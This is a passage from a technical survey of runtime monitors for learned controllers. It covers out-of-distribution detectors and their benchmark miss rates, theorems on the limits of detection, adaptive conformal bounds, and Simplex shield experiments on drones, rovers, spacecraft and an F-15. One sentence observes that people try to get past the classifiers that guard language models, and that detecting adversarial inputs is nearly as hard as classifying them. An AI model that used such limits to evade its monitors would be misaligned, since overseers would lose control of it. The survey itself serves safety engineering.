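The starting beliefs can come from the backup. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the learned system with a conventionally verifiable safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, because this subsystem justifies stronger beliefs than the learned system could alone. Evidence can then build up gradually through what *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages and uses the safe operation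 so far to decide how much more driving to risk.

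## Theorems and benchmarks on detecting unfamiliar conditions

The monitor for the car in front of the wall needs only a distance and a speed, but a learned component that works from camera images or text has no such simple safe set. One example is TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. For such components, engineers usually settle for a monitor that checks whether an input resembles the training data. Researchers call this check *out-of-distribution detection* and the monitor a *detector*.

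### Four kinds of detector

Most detectors reduce an input to a single score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

*Confidence scores* are computed from the network's output. A classifier gives each class a raw score z, then converts the scores to probabilities by dividing each eᶻ by the sum of them all. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the top probability is low. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 1 give a top probability of 96%. Scores of 1, −3 and −3, each 4 lower, give the same top probability. The "energy" score, which is the logarithm of the sum, is 5.04 for the first set and 1.04 for the second, so it distinguishes them.

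*Feature distance* uses a network's features, the numbers it computes internally, usually those in the layer just before the output. The detector stores the average features of each class in the training data and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its usual spread. If one feature typically varies by 2 and another by 0.5, a shift of 3 counts as 1.5 units in the first and 6 in the second.

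*Activation records* store which internal values occurred during training. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe a detector called Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box around the training features and raises an alarm for anything outside it. They found that it works slightly better when engineers leave out training examples the network gets wrong, because these tend to be outliers that stretch the box. Another detector, GRAM, records how strongly neurons in the same layer fire together.

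*Reconstruction error* measures how poorly a second network, an autoencoder, rebuilds an image after compressing it into a short list of numbers. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild familiar images, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar one. This method doesn't use the watched network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that only such methods should count as detecting unfamiliar data. An alarm from inside the watched network could mean either a strange input or a mistake about an ordinary one.

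### Missed detections at a fixed false-alarm rate

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. Researchers call this share the "false positive rate" because they treat acceptance as the positive result. In safety terms, it is the missed-detection rate.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on pictures of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. The classifiers recognised types of almond, wheat, seed or general food with 93 to 96% accuracy, and anything outside their classes counted as unfamiliar. GRAM did best overall. Here are its missed-detection rates beside those of the simplest detector, the top probability:

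| Unfamiliar images | GRAM, 5% false alarms | GRAM, 1% false alarms | Top probability, 5% | Top probability, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 36% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass | 20% | 37% | 61% | 83% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0% | 0% | 57% | 76% |
| Artificial faults, such as camera failure | 0.4% | 2% | 62% | 80% |

Krumpl and colleagues consider a 5% false alarm rate too high for practical use, since a sorting plant would throw away a twentieth of its good product. At that rate, a monitor checking ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and even at 1% it would raise one every ten seconds.

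Some strange failures don't show up in the averages. In the almond task, at a 5% false alarm rate, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

Results are worse on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a detector that missed 39% of unfamiliar images on average when it raised false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. A detector based on the classifier's top probability missed 58% at the same false-alarm rate. The new detector's miss rate ranged from 15% on the easiest of five test sets to 70% on the hardest.

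*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) draws a harder test from ImageNet's own validation images. Some of these are mislabelled, and 655 show things that belong to none of the thousand classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of the 655 images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the lowest miss rate with a classifier trained on ImageNet was 64%. Because the images had already fooled human labellers, they test detection of close lookalikes and are a poor guide to how a detector would perform in fog.

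### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Monitors are meant to catch errors, but unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

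They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the true labels. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, which the network could not get right, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All of the missed errors were on familiar images.

In service, the share of errors made on familiar images could be far higher, because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, as one tested network did, and 1% of the images it receives show something new. In 10,000 images, it makes about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones. A detector that flagged every new image and no familiar ones would miss 86% of the errors.

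Dario and colleagues measured errors directly, using a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images. They added three monitors. The first checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approved approach, the second checked simple image properties such as brightness, and the third checked that the network's internal values fell within set ranges. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all images.

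That is a poor result, because the three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The activation boxes did better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The other two did little better than chance, although one of them, the position check, is meant to enforce the conditions of use rather than to find errors.

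The ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The boxes caught only 6% of those errors, while the check on image properties rejected every image. That check was also too strict in heavy fog, where it rejected 95% of the images even though the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

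*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the internal features the landing network relies on for its answer are present. These features can be missing even when the image looks normal and the network's output is confident.

### When detection can be learned

Better engineering may improve these figures, but no amount of familiar data can remove some limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out some of these in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection *learnable* if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. It must do so for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration, however common that kind is.

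Detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap in any way at all. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones are the same plain grey. If 1% of all images are unfamiliar, then 1,000 images include 99 familiar grey ones and 5 unfamiliar grey ones, so the detector should accept grey. If half of all images are unfamiliar, there are 50 familiar grey ones and 250 unfamiliar grey ones, so it should reject grey. The training data contain only familiar images and look identical in both cases, so no algorithm can get both right. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the two cars with different brakes.

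Even without overlap, detection is not learnable under three conditions:

- For every input, the detector could in principle learn to flag it.
- The detector can accept infinitely many inputs.
- The detector has limited complexity, or more exactly a finite *VC dimension*, which measures how many points it can divide up in every possible way.

This result is surprising because limited complexity normally helps learning. Detection is difficult because training examples leave gaps, and the examples don't show which gaps contain unfamiliar inputs.

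For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. When there is only one familiar class, the detector must be able to represent almost every way of dividing these images into familiar and unfamiliar.

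Detection can be learned for narrower problems, where there are finitely many familiar datasets and a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues expect these conditions to hold for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. The sorting-machine results fit that expectation, since GRAM missed none of the unrelated photographs but 36% of the other foods. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

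*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that such results are too pessimistic. It shows that several negative results become positive under "non-uniform" learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This is an improvement in theory, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell when there is enough data.

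### Inputs designed to fool the network

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting the alteration is not much easier than classifying the altered input correctly.

Take a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust at distance ε around an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

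1. Given an altered input within ε/2 of x, run the original classifier. If it gives a label, use that label, which must be correct.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for something that it accepts. There is always at least one such input, namely x itself.
3. Use the label of whatever the search finds. That input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct too.

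A similar argument turns a robust classifier at ε/2 into a robust detector at ε. The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network, so the proof doesn't yield a practical classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. The construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

If a detector is 90% robust when each pixel of a small photograph can change by 8/255 of its range, then there must be a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4/255. The best classifier known at the time was about 79% robust at that level. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claimed robustness of 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

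The theorem concerns the worst change within a given distance, so it doesn't show that fog or a dirty lens is equally hard to detect. The theorem matters most where people try to get past the monitor, as they do with the classifiers that guard language models.

### Retraining the watched model

Guérin and colleagues point out that a network with new weights makes different errors, so its ideal monitor is different too. This is true even if the old monitor was perfect.

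Detectors that read the network's internal values have a more immediate problem, because an update can change those values without changing the network's answers. Suppose an update doubles every feature in the last hidden layer and halves the weights applied to them. The network gives the same answers as before, but a detector that still uses the old averages or boxes could raise alarms on ordinary images. A real update is less uniform, and it could equally well move unfamiliar inputs inside the old boxes, where the detector would miss them.

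Refitting the detector corrects its stored values but may not restore its performance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of one image network, which shared an architecture and training images but differed in training method. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in scores. The pairing of training method and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone.

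Several detectors did best, or close to it, on the network with standard training, which their designers probably used to develop them. SCALE, which reshapes the network's internal activity before scoring it, had the best average rank but varied a lot between versions of the network. GRAM came second and was steadier, with an average score only 1.7 points below its score with standard training. An engineer who expects to retrain the network might prefer GRAM.

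More accurate networks did not reliably make detection easier. Detection scores rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76%, then fell very slightly (correlation −0.08), so it is safer to conclude that accuracy does not predict how well a detector will work. The networks were also trained with very different methods, and an owner who repeats the same method each month with slightly newer data may see smaller changes.

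One of the main attractions of the Simplex architecture is that the main controller can change without a new proof. Retraining weakens this advantage. If the detector uses the main controller's features, each update also changes the monitor, which must then be verified again. A reconstruction detector doesn't depend on those features, but it can still go out of date. If the new model has learned to handle snow, the old detector will keep raising alarms about snow until someone retrains it.

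In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend testing monitors like any other software, logging what they miss, and recalibrating them at set intervals if the model keeps learning. Because such a model keeps changing, its monitor is always somewhat out of date between recalibrations.

### A bound on the long-run error rate

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around each prediction and controls how often the true value falls outside it, rather than judging whether the input is unfamiliar.

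Suppose a network estimates a car's distance from a wall. Engineers collect 999 images with measured distances, sort the network's errors by size and take the 900th smallest, say 0.4 metres. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 errors. The true distance therefore has a 90% chance of being within 0.4 metres of the estimate. A monitor could brake the car whenever that range includes a distance too short to stop in.

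Distribution shift breaks this argument, because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any place. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, repair it by adjusting the margin after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and αₜ is the setting that determines the current margin. A lower αₜ gives a wider margin. errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

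The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, the next prediction can't miss, and the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the range becomes empty, the next prediction must miss, and the setting falls. The setting therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total movement is γ times the accumulated difference between the target and the actual misses, so that difference can't grow without limit. After T predictions,

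|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting setting. If that is 0.1, the step is 0.005 and there are 10,000 predictions, the bound is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The average miss rate must then be between 8.2% and 11.8%, whatever happens to the data.

The bound also holds when the model is retrained. Gibbs and Candès allow the model to change at every step, and their proof assumes nothing about how the model makes predictions, so the bound is unusually well suited to online learning.

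They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would vary from day to day. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed margin failed badly for Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the adaptive one stayed close to its 90% target. But the method requires the true outcome after each prediction. In a market, that outcome is known a day later, but a car would need another sensor or some way to work out afterwards how far away the wall had been.

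The guarantee can also be useless in practice. A system that gave an infinite margin nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time would meet the 90% target exactly but provide no information about the wall.

Most importantly, the bound applies to the average miss rate, not to the next decision. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls it a weaker guarantee than the ordinary conformal one. Suppose the car makes ten estimates a second, almost perfectly, for three minutes. Those 1,800 successes can raise the setting from 0.1 to 1, which shrinks the margin to zero. If the lighting then changes and the estimates become badly wrong, the car could miss 223 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. The miss rate over the whole drive would be 11%, well within the bound, but for 22 seconds the car's margin would not have contained the wall.

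## Experiments with robots and simulated vehicles

Most monitors in robot experiments measure positions, speeds or distances, so they don't have to recognise unfamiliar images. The Simplex theorem already establishes that such a system is safe if its assumptions hold. Experiments can measure how often the backup has to act and how much this reduces performance, and they sometimes show which assumption fails first.

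### A drone with three monitors

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built a programming framework for runtime assurance and used it to protect a simulated surveillance drone. One monitor kept the drone away from obstacles, another landed it before the battery ran out, and a third rejected flight plans that passed through obstacles. The team had deliberately put bugs into the route planner. The main flight controller came from a standard autopilot and was not learned, but Simplex treats any unproven controller the same way.

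On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the main controller alone, which could let it hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with both. Adding the backup to the main controller therefore made the flight 40% longer, compared with 140% for using the backup alone.

The team then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The main controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and a backup took over and averted a likely failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched control to the backup, but the computer did not run the backup program soon enough. If those 109 cases don't include any of the crashes, the backup failed in about a quarter of the emergencies.

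The Simplex proof assumes that the backup acts on time, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one. They also didn't report results for the same 104 hours without protection, so their results don't show how many crashes the monitors prevented.

### Retraining while the backup drives

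In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues use each takeover by the backup controller to improve the main controller, a neural network. While the backup drives, the network keeps producing commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led. If a command would have taken the machine out of the safe set, the network gets a large penalty, and a learning algorithm adjusts its weights. The retrained network gets control back once the machine is clear of danger.

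They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the backup took over in 456. It drove for a total of 70,974 steps of a tenth of a second, an average of 15.6 seconds per affected run. That is slightly longer than an average run by the original network alone.

To see whether the network itself had improved, they ran it without protection from the same 1,000 starting points at four stages of retraining. A run ended if the network proposed a command that would have taken the system out of the safe set.

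| Updates during takeovers | Reached the target | Proposed an unsafe command | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

The network became safer at every stage, although for a while it ran out of time more often. These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because takeovers concentrate the training on situations that the rover meets and the network handles badly. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so the table shows improvement in only one familiar field. The network still made eight unsafe proposals in 1,000 runs, so the monitor remains necessary.

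Their other test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a diabetic patient. Its backup can only turn the pump off, because nothing can take back insulin that the patient has already received. The team deliberately gave the network too little training. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On its own, the original network proposed an unsafe dose in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in none. (The paper also gives a total of 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers.)

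The method relies on a simulation to evaluate commands that the machine never carried out, so a wrong estimate of how well the rover brakes would cause errors in both the training and the monitor.

### Learning behind a shield

Engineers can also use runtime assurance from the start of training, when a network tries commands almost at random. Researchers often call this a *shield*. It protects the machine but also changes the experience the network learns from.

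Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a simulated pendulum. In one, the backup's command replaced each unsafe command, and the training record contained only the replacement, so the network was never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. In the other, the record kept the unsafe command with a penalty attached, and the backup then ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised networks never did. Two different learning algorithms gave the same result.

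In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied shields on a much larger scale. They trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each one 100 times with the shield and 100 times without. In their main task, a simulated spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the two spacecraft get closer.

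These results are for movement in two dimensions, using a common learning algorithm called PPO and a Simplex shield that simulates the backup's path. Each percentage of time is the average number of steps affected divided by the average length of a run.

| Training | Docked, shield on | Time under backup control | Docked, shield off | Time over the speed limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 73% | 30% | 27% | 45% |
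| No shield, penalty for speeding | 91% | 0.1% | 93% | 0.1% |
| Shield, no penalty | 92% | 28% | 34% | 84% |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 73% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Shield, backup's commands in the record | 2% | 65% | 0% | 68% |

Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent on the shield if it does much worse without it. By this definition, the controllers trained with a shield and no penalty were dependent, since their success rate fell from 92% to 34% without it. The top row of the table contradicts the paper's conclusion that only controllers trained with a shield can become dependent. The controllers in that row had never had a shield in training, and their success rate still fell from 73% to 27%. A shield can raise the success rate of any reckless controller, so a drop when it is removed doesn't prove that the shield caused the recklessness, and the missing penalty seems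 to matter more.

Training with a shield may still have done some harm. In two dimensions, penalised controllers trained with a shield docked 46% of the time when tested without it, compared with 93% for those that never had one. In three dimensions, the shielded group did better, docking 92% of the time compared with 79%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the shield.

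The size of the penalties may partly explain this. A controller lost 0.001 points for each intervention and at least 0.1 for speeding, and earned 1 for docking. An effective shield rarely gives a controller the chance to speed, so the controller could rely on the shield 100 times and lose only a tenth of what it earned by docking. A larger penalty for interventions might have removed the dependence, but the team left that for later work.

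Success rates alone can also mislead. Some controllers trained behind a safety filter, with the same small penalty, docked 80% of the time after the filter was removed but broke the speed limit 39% of the time. The best results came from a Simplex shield with a safe set worked out in advance. It intervened only at the last moment, which left the controller freer to explore. Controllers trained with this shield and the penalty docked about 90% of the time once the shield was removed, and they exceeded the speed limit for only about one step per run.

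The study also concludes that a shield helps PPO more than it helps SAC, another learning algorithm. That comparison is weak because the SAC controllers rarely learned to dock. Their best success rate in any set-up was 11%, and the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

Published benchmarks of shielded learning deserve some suspicion too. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some had started only the shielded controllers from easier positions. Others had made the unshielded controllers continue learning after a crash, or tuned the settings of only the shielded ones. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these differences.

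A more recent benchmark, *Learning When to Act* (2026), found a clear benefit from using a shield with a penalty. Its simulated controllers choose each command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Without the shield and penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its target state on one measure. The researchers removed the shield and the penalty together, so it is unclear which of them had helped. When they fixed the waiting time for the pendulum, the shield overrode the learned controller with the backup in 80.6% of the steps.

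### Backups that nobody has proved safe

Simplex normally requires a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement by having the monitor always keep one plan that it has already checked. Each step works like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
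2. The backup extends that command into a full plan.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan breaks no rule and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the next command of whichever plan is now stored.

Either controller can be wrong without causing harm, but the monitor must be correct and its model of the plant must be accurate.

In one test, 12 simulated robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The researchers made both controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. The monitor rejected ten plans, and every robot arrived. No two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

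Another test used simulated F-16 fighters that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks from the early ACAS Xu prototype, which Bak and Tran later showed could steer aircraft into collisions. The monitor had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, and Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

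The four-aircraft test measured excessive caution. The networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were both safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and changed their routes much less.

A margin of half a foot is enough only because the monitor and the simulated aircraft use the same equations. Computing time is also a problem. Mehmood and colleagues could simulate one aircraft 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, or fifteen aircraft, one after another, less than four times faster. At that speed, the two seconds between decisions would be enough to simulate about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster or parallel computers could solve this. If a check doesn't finish in time, the system stays safe by following its stored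 plan, but the main controller then has no influence.

### Tests on real machines

A monitor with a wrong model of the machine can let it go too far before intervening, as with the car with weak brakes. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tried to address this problem on a real quadrotor in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Their system learns a model of the disturbances acting on the vehicle and uses it to calculate the safe set. It also checks whether recent measurements fit that model, and if they don't, the backup takes over earlier.

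They tested the check by pointing a fan sideways at the quadrotor about 45 seconds into a flight. Resisting the wind used some of the quadrotor's control effort, which affected its height in a way the model didn't include. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the system quickly detected the mismatch near the floor, and the backup kept the quadrotor away from the ground. The team had turned off the recalculation of the safe set for this test, so the improvement came from the check. This is only one comparison, but it used a real disturbance that the model had left out. The method still requires the mismatch to show up while the vehicle can recover.

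A drone's controller can restrict its learning, as well as its flight, when its model is uncertain. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor that updates its disturbance model in flight but limits the effect of updates that are too uncertain to trust. This resembles Åström's advice to stop adapting when the data are poor. The method has not yet been tested on hardware.

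Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control a real pendulum and a small rover. They ran each network on the same computer as its monitor and backup, but in a separate compartment, so that a software crash or an attack there could not disable the monitor or backup.

They prevented chatter on the pendulum by using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated safe set. The backup takes control at 1 and returns it only when the index has fallen to 0.1. Phan and colleagues' rover also uses two thresholds. At full speed, its backup takes control 41 centimetres from an obstacle, and it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

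When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard and the network began to lose control, the backup steadied the pendulum and the network then resumed. But the monitor checked only the current state and didn't predict the next one. In principle, one bad command could have taken the pendulum beyond recovery, so the Simplex theorem doesn't strictly apply. Nesti and colleagues accepted this because the estimated safe set was conservative, the problem never occurred in their tests, and time was short. A command could take up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available to pass through the network and back.

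The rover drove down a corridor about two metres wide. Its backup lowered the speed limit as walls or obstacles got closer, then stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

The team kept the side warning zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in such a narrow corridor. They judged this safe because the network's speed commands were limited to 1 metre per second. They then simulated an attack that doubled this limit. The rover still finished its course, but the argument for the small side zones no longer held. An update that made the network drive the rover faster could also undermine the argument. Most of these tests were single demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often the machines failed without protection.

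### Safe but stuck

A safety filter can sometimes cause a system to fail at its task. One of Hamilton and colleagues' filters for docking in three dimensions intervened at every step. Controllers that docked 80% of the time without this filter docked only 3% of the time with it.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to reduce unnecessary braking in a simulated car. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, pairs the car's neural network with a monitor, a simpler LiDAR detector that provably finds obstacles that are tall enough and within a certain range. If the network misses one, the car brakes to a stop. But the monitor doesn't know where the lanes are, so the car may also stop for something parked in the next lane. The new design gives the monitor the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so that the car can ease off the throttle for such an obstacle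 instead of stopping.

To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 1 route completed |
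| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 7 routes completed |

With an obstacle in the next lane, the completed routes took about 15 seconds with either form of protection and 10.5 seconds without. The simulation ended whenever the car braked to a halt, so the table can't show whether the car could have started moving again. In a separate simulator, the monitor could send the planner a report of the missed obstacle instead of braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

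The drawback is that the monitor now depends on the network. The safety proof covers only faults in obstacle detection, and the risk rises if lane detection fails too. Suppose a lane fault causes a crash 10% of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the monitor. When both faults occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 10% chance of a crash with the old design and 32.5% with the new one.

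They treat the two kinds of fault as independent. But in their car, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, so a single problem could plausibly cause faults in both. Retraining the network also changes the monitor's inputs, so engineers would have to check the monitor again, as with detectors that read a network's features.

A vehicle can also drive safely but fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel. The car completed 44% of 108 missions both without protection and with a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only for driving hazards. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish the mission raised this to 73%. In a test of 36 missions with a learned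 controller, the car completed 28% without protection, 25% with conventional Simplex and 75% with the new monitor.

The monitors that intervened less often had higher success rates. A monitor that checked only the current state of the mission intervened about 30 times per run, and success stayed at 44% because the monitor often acted too late. The predictive monitor intervened about 17 times per run when it looked one step ahead, with a success rate of 52%, and about five times when it looked four steps ahead, with a success rate of 72%.

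Even with no faults present, the predictive monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. These figures may come from very few runs, since all the success rates in that test are multiples of one sixth.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the new monitor. The backup took over in all 30, and 24 of the failures involved a breach of ordinary driving safety. This backup kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, but nobody had proved that it could keep the car safe.

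### What the simulators take for granted

In most of these simulations, the monitor and the simulated machine follow the same equations, so the monitor's model is automatically accurate, as the method assumes. The fan test could check that assumption because it used real air. The drone simulation exposed late switches to the backup controller because it ran the control software on an ordinary operating system. A simulation that switched controllers instantly would have missed those 34 crashes.

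Simulations usually simplify perception as well. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers have access to the full state of the machine. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work, the lane estimates are correct and obstacles stand still. Simulations with these assumptions would not reveal a problem like the reflective walls that caused errors in the racing car's LiDAR readings.

Experiments that inject faults can show what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur. Even what happens after a fault remains uncertain when there are few runs. Ten independent runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 26%. Repeating the same scene ten times provides less evidence than running ten different scenes.

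The choice of scene also affects what counts as safe. The road in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had no other traffic, so a car that stopped in its lane put nobody at risk, whereas robotaxis that stop on real streets can block the vehicles behind them.

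## Flight and taxi tests of learning controllers

In 2006, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California tested both strategies on one aircraft, an NF-15B, which is a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards (small extra wings in front of the main ones). A neural network learned in flight under an update law that had a Lyapunov proof, and monitors could disconnect the network and return the aircraft to conventional control.

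NASA wanted to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The flight computers simulated damage by freezing half of the tail or making the aircraft less stable in pitch. The network received no information about what had failed.

### The learning law

A reference model converts the pilot's stick movements into a target rate of roll or pitch. The controller uses simplified equations of flight to work out which surfaces to move, and ordinary feedback corrects the remaining error. After damage, the equations no longer fit the aircraft, so the network adds its own correction.

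Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, describe separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw, with six, seven and ten inputs. The inputs include sensor readings and control commands. Each network multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Eighty times a second, the weights change according to the law

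Ẇ = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

Here W is a weight and B is the input it multiplies. Z combines the current tracking error with its running total, G sets the learning speed, and L sets the damping strength. The first term changes the weight whenever the error and the input are correlated, as in the simpler adaptive controllers. The second term pulls the weight towards zero, as leakage does, but its effect fades as the error shrinks and stops once the aircraft follows the reference model.

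The engineers removed the products of inputs that such a network normally uses, partly to make it learn faster. Its output is therefore a weighted sum, the case a Lyapunov proof can handle.

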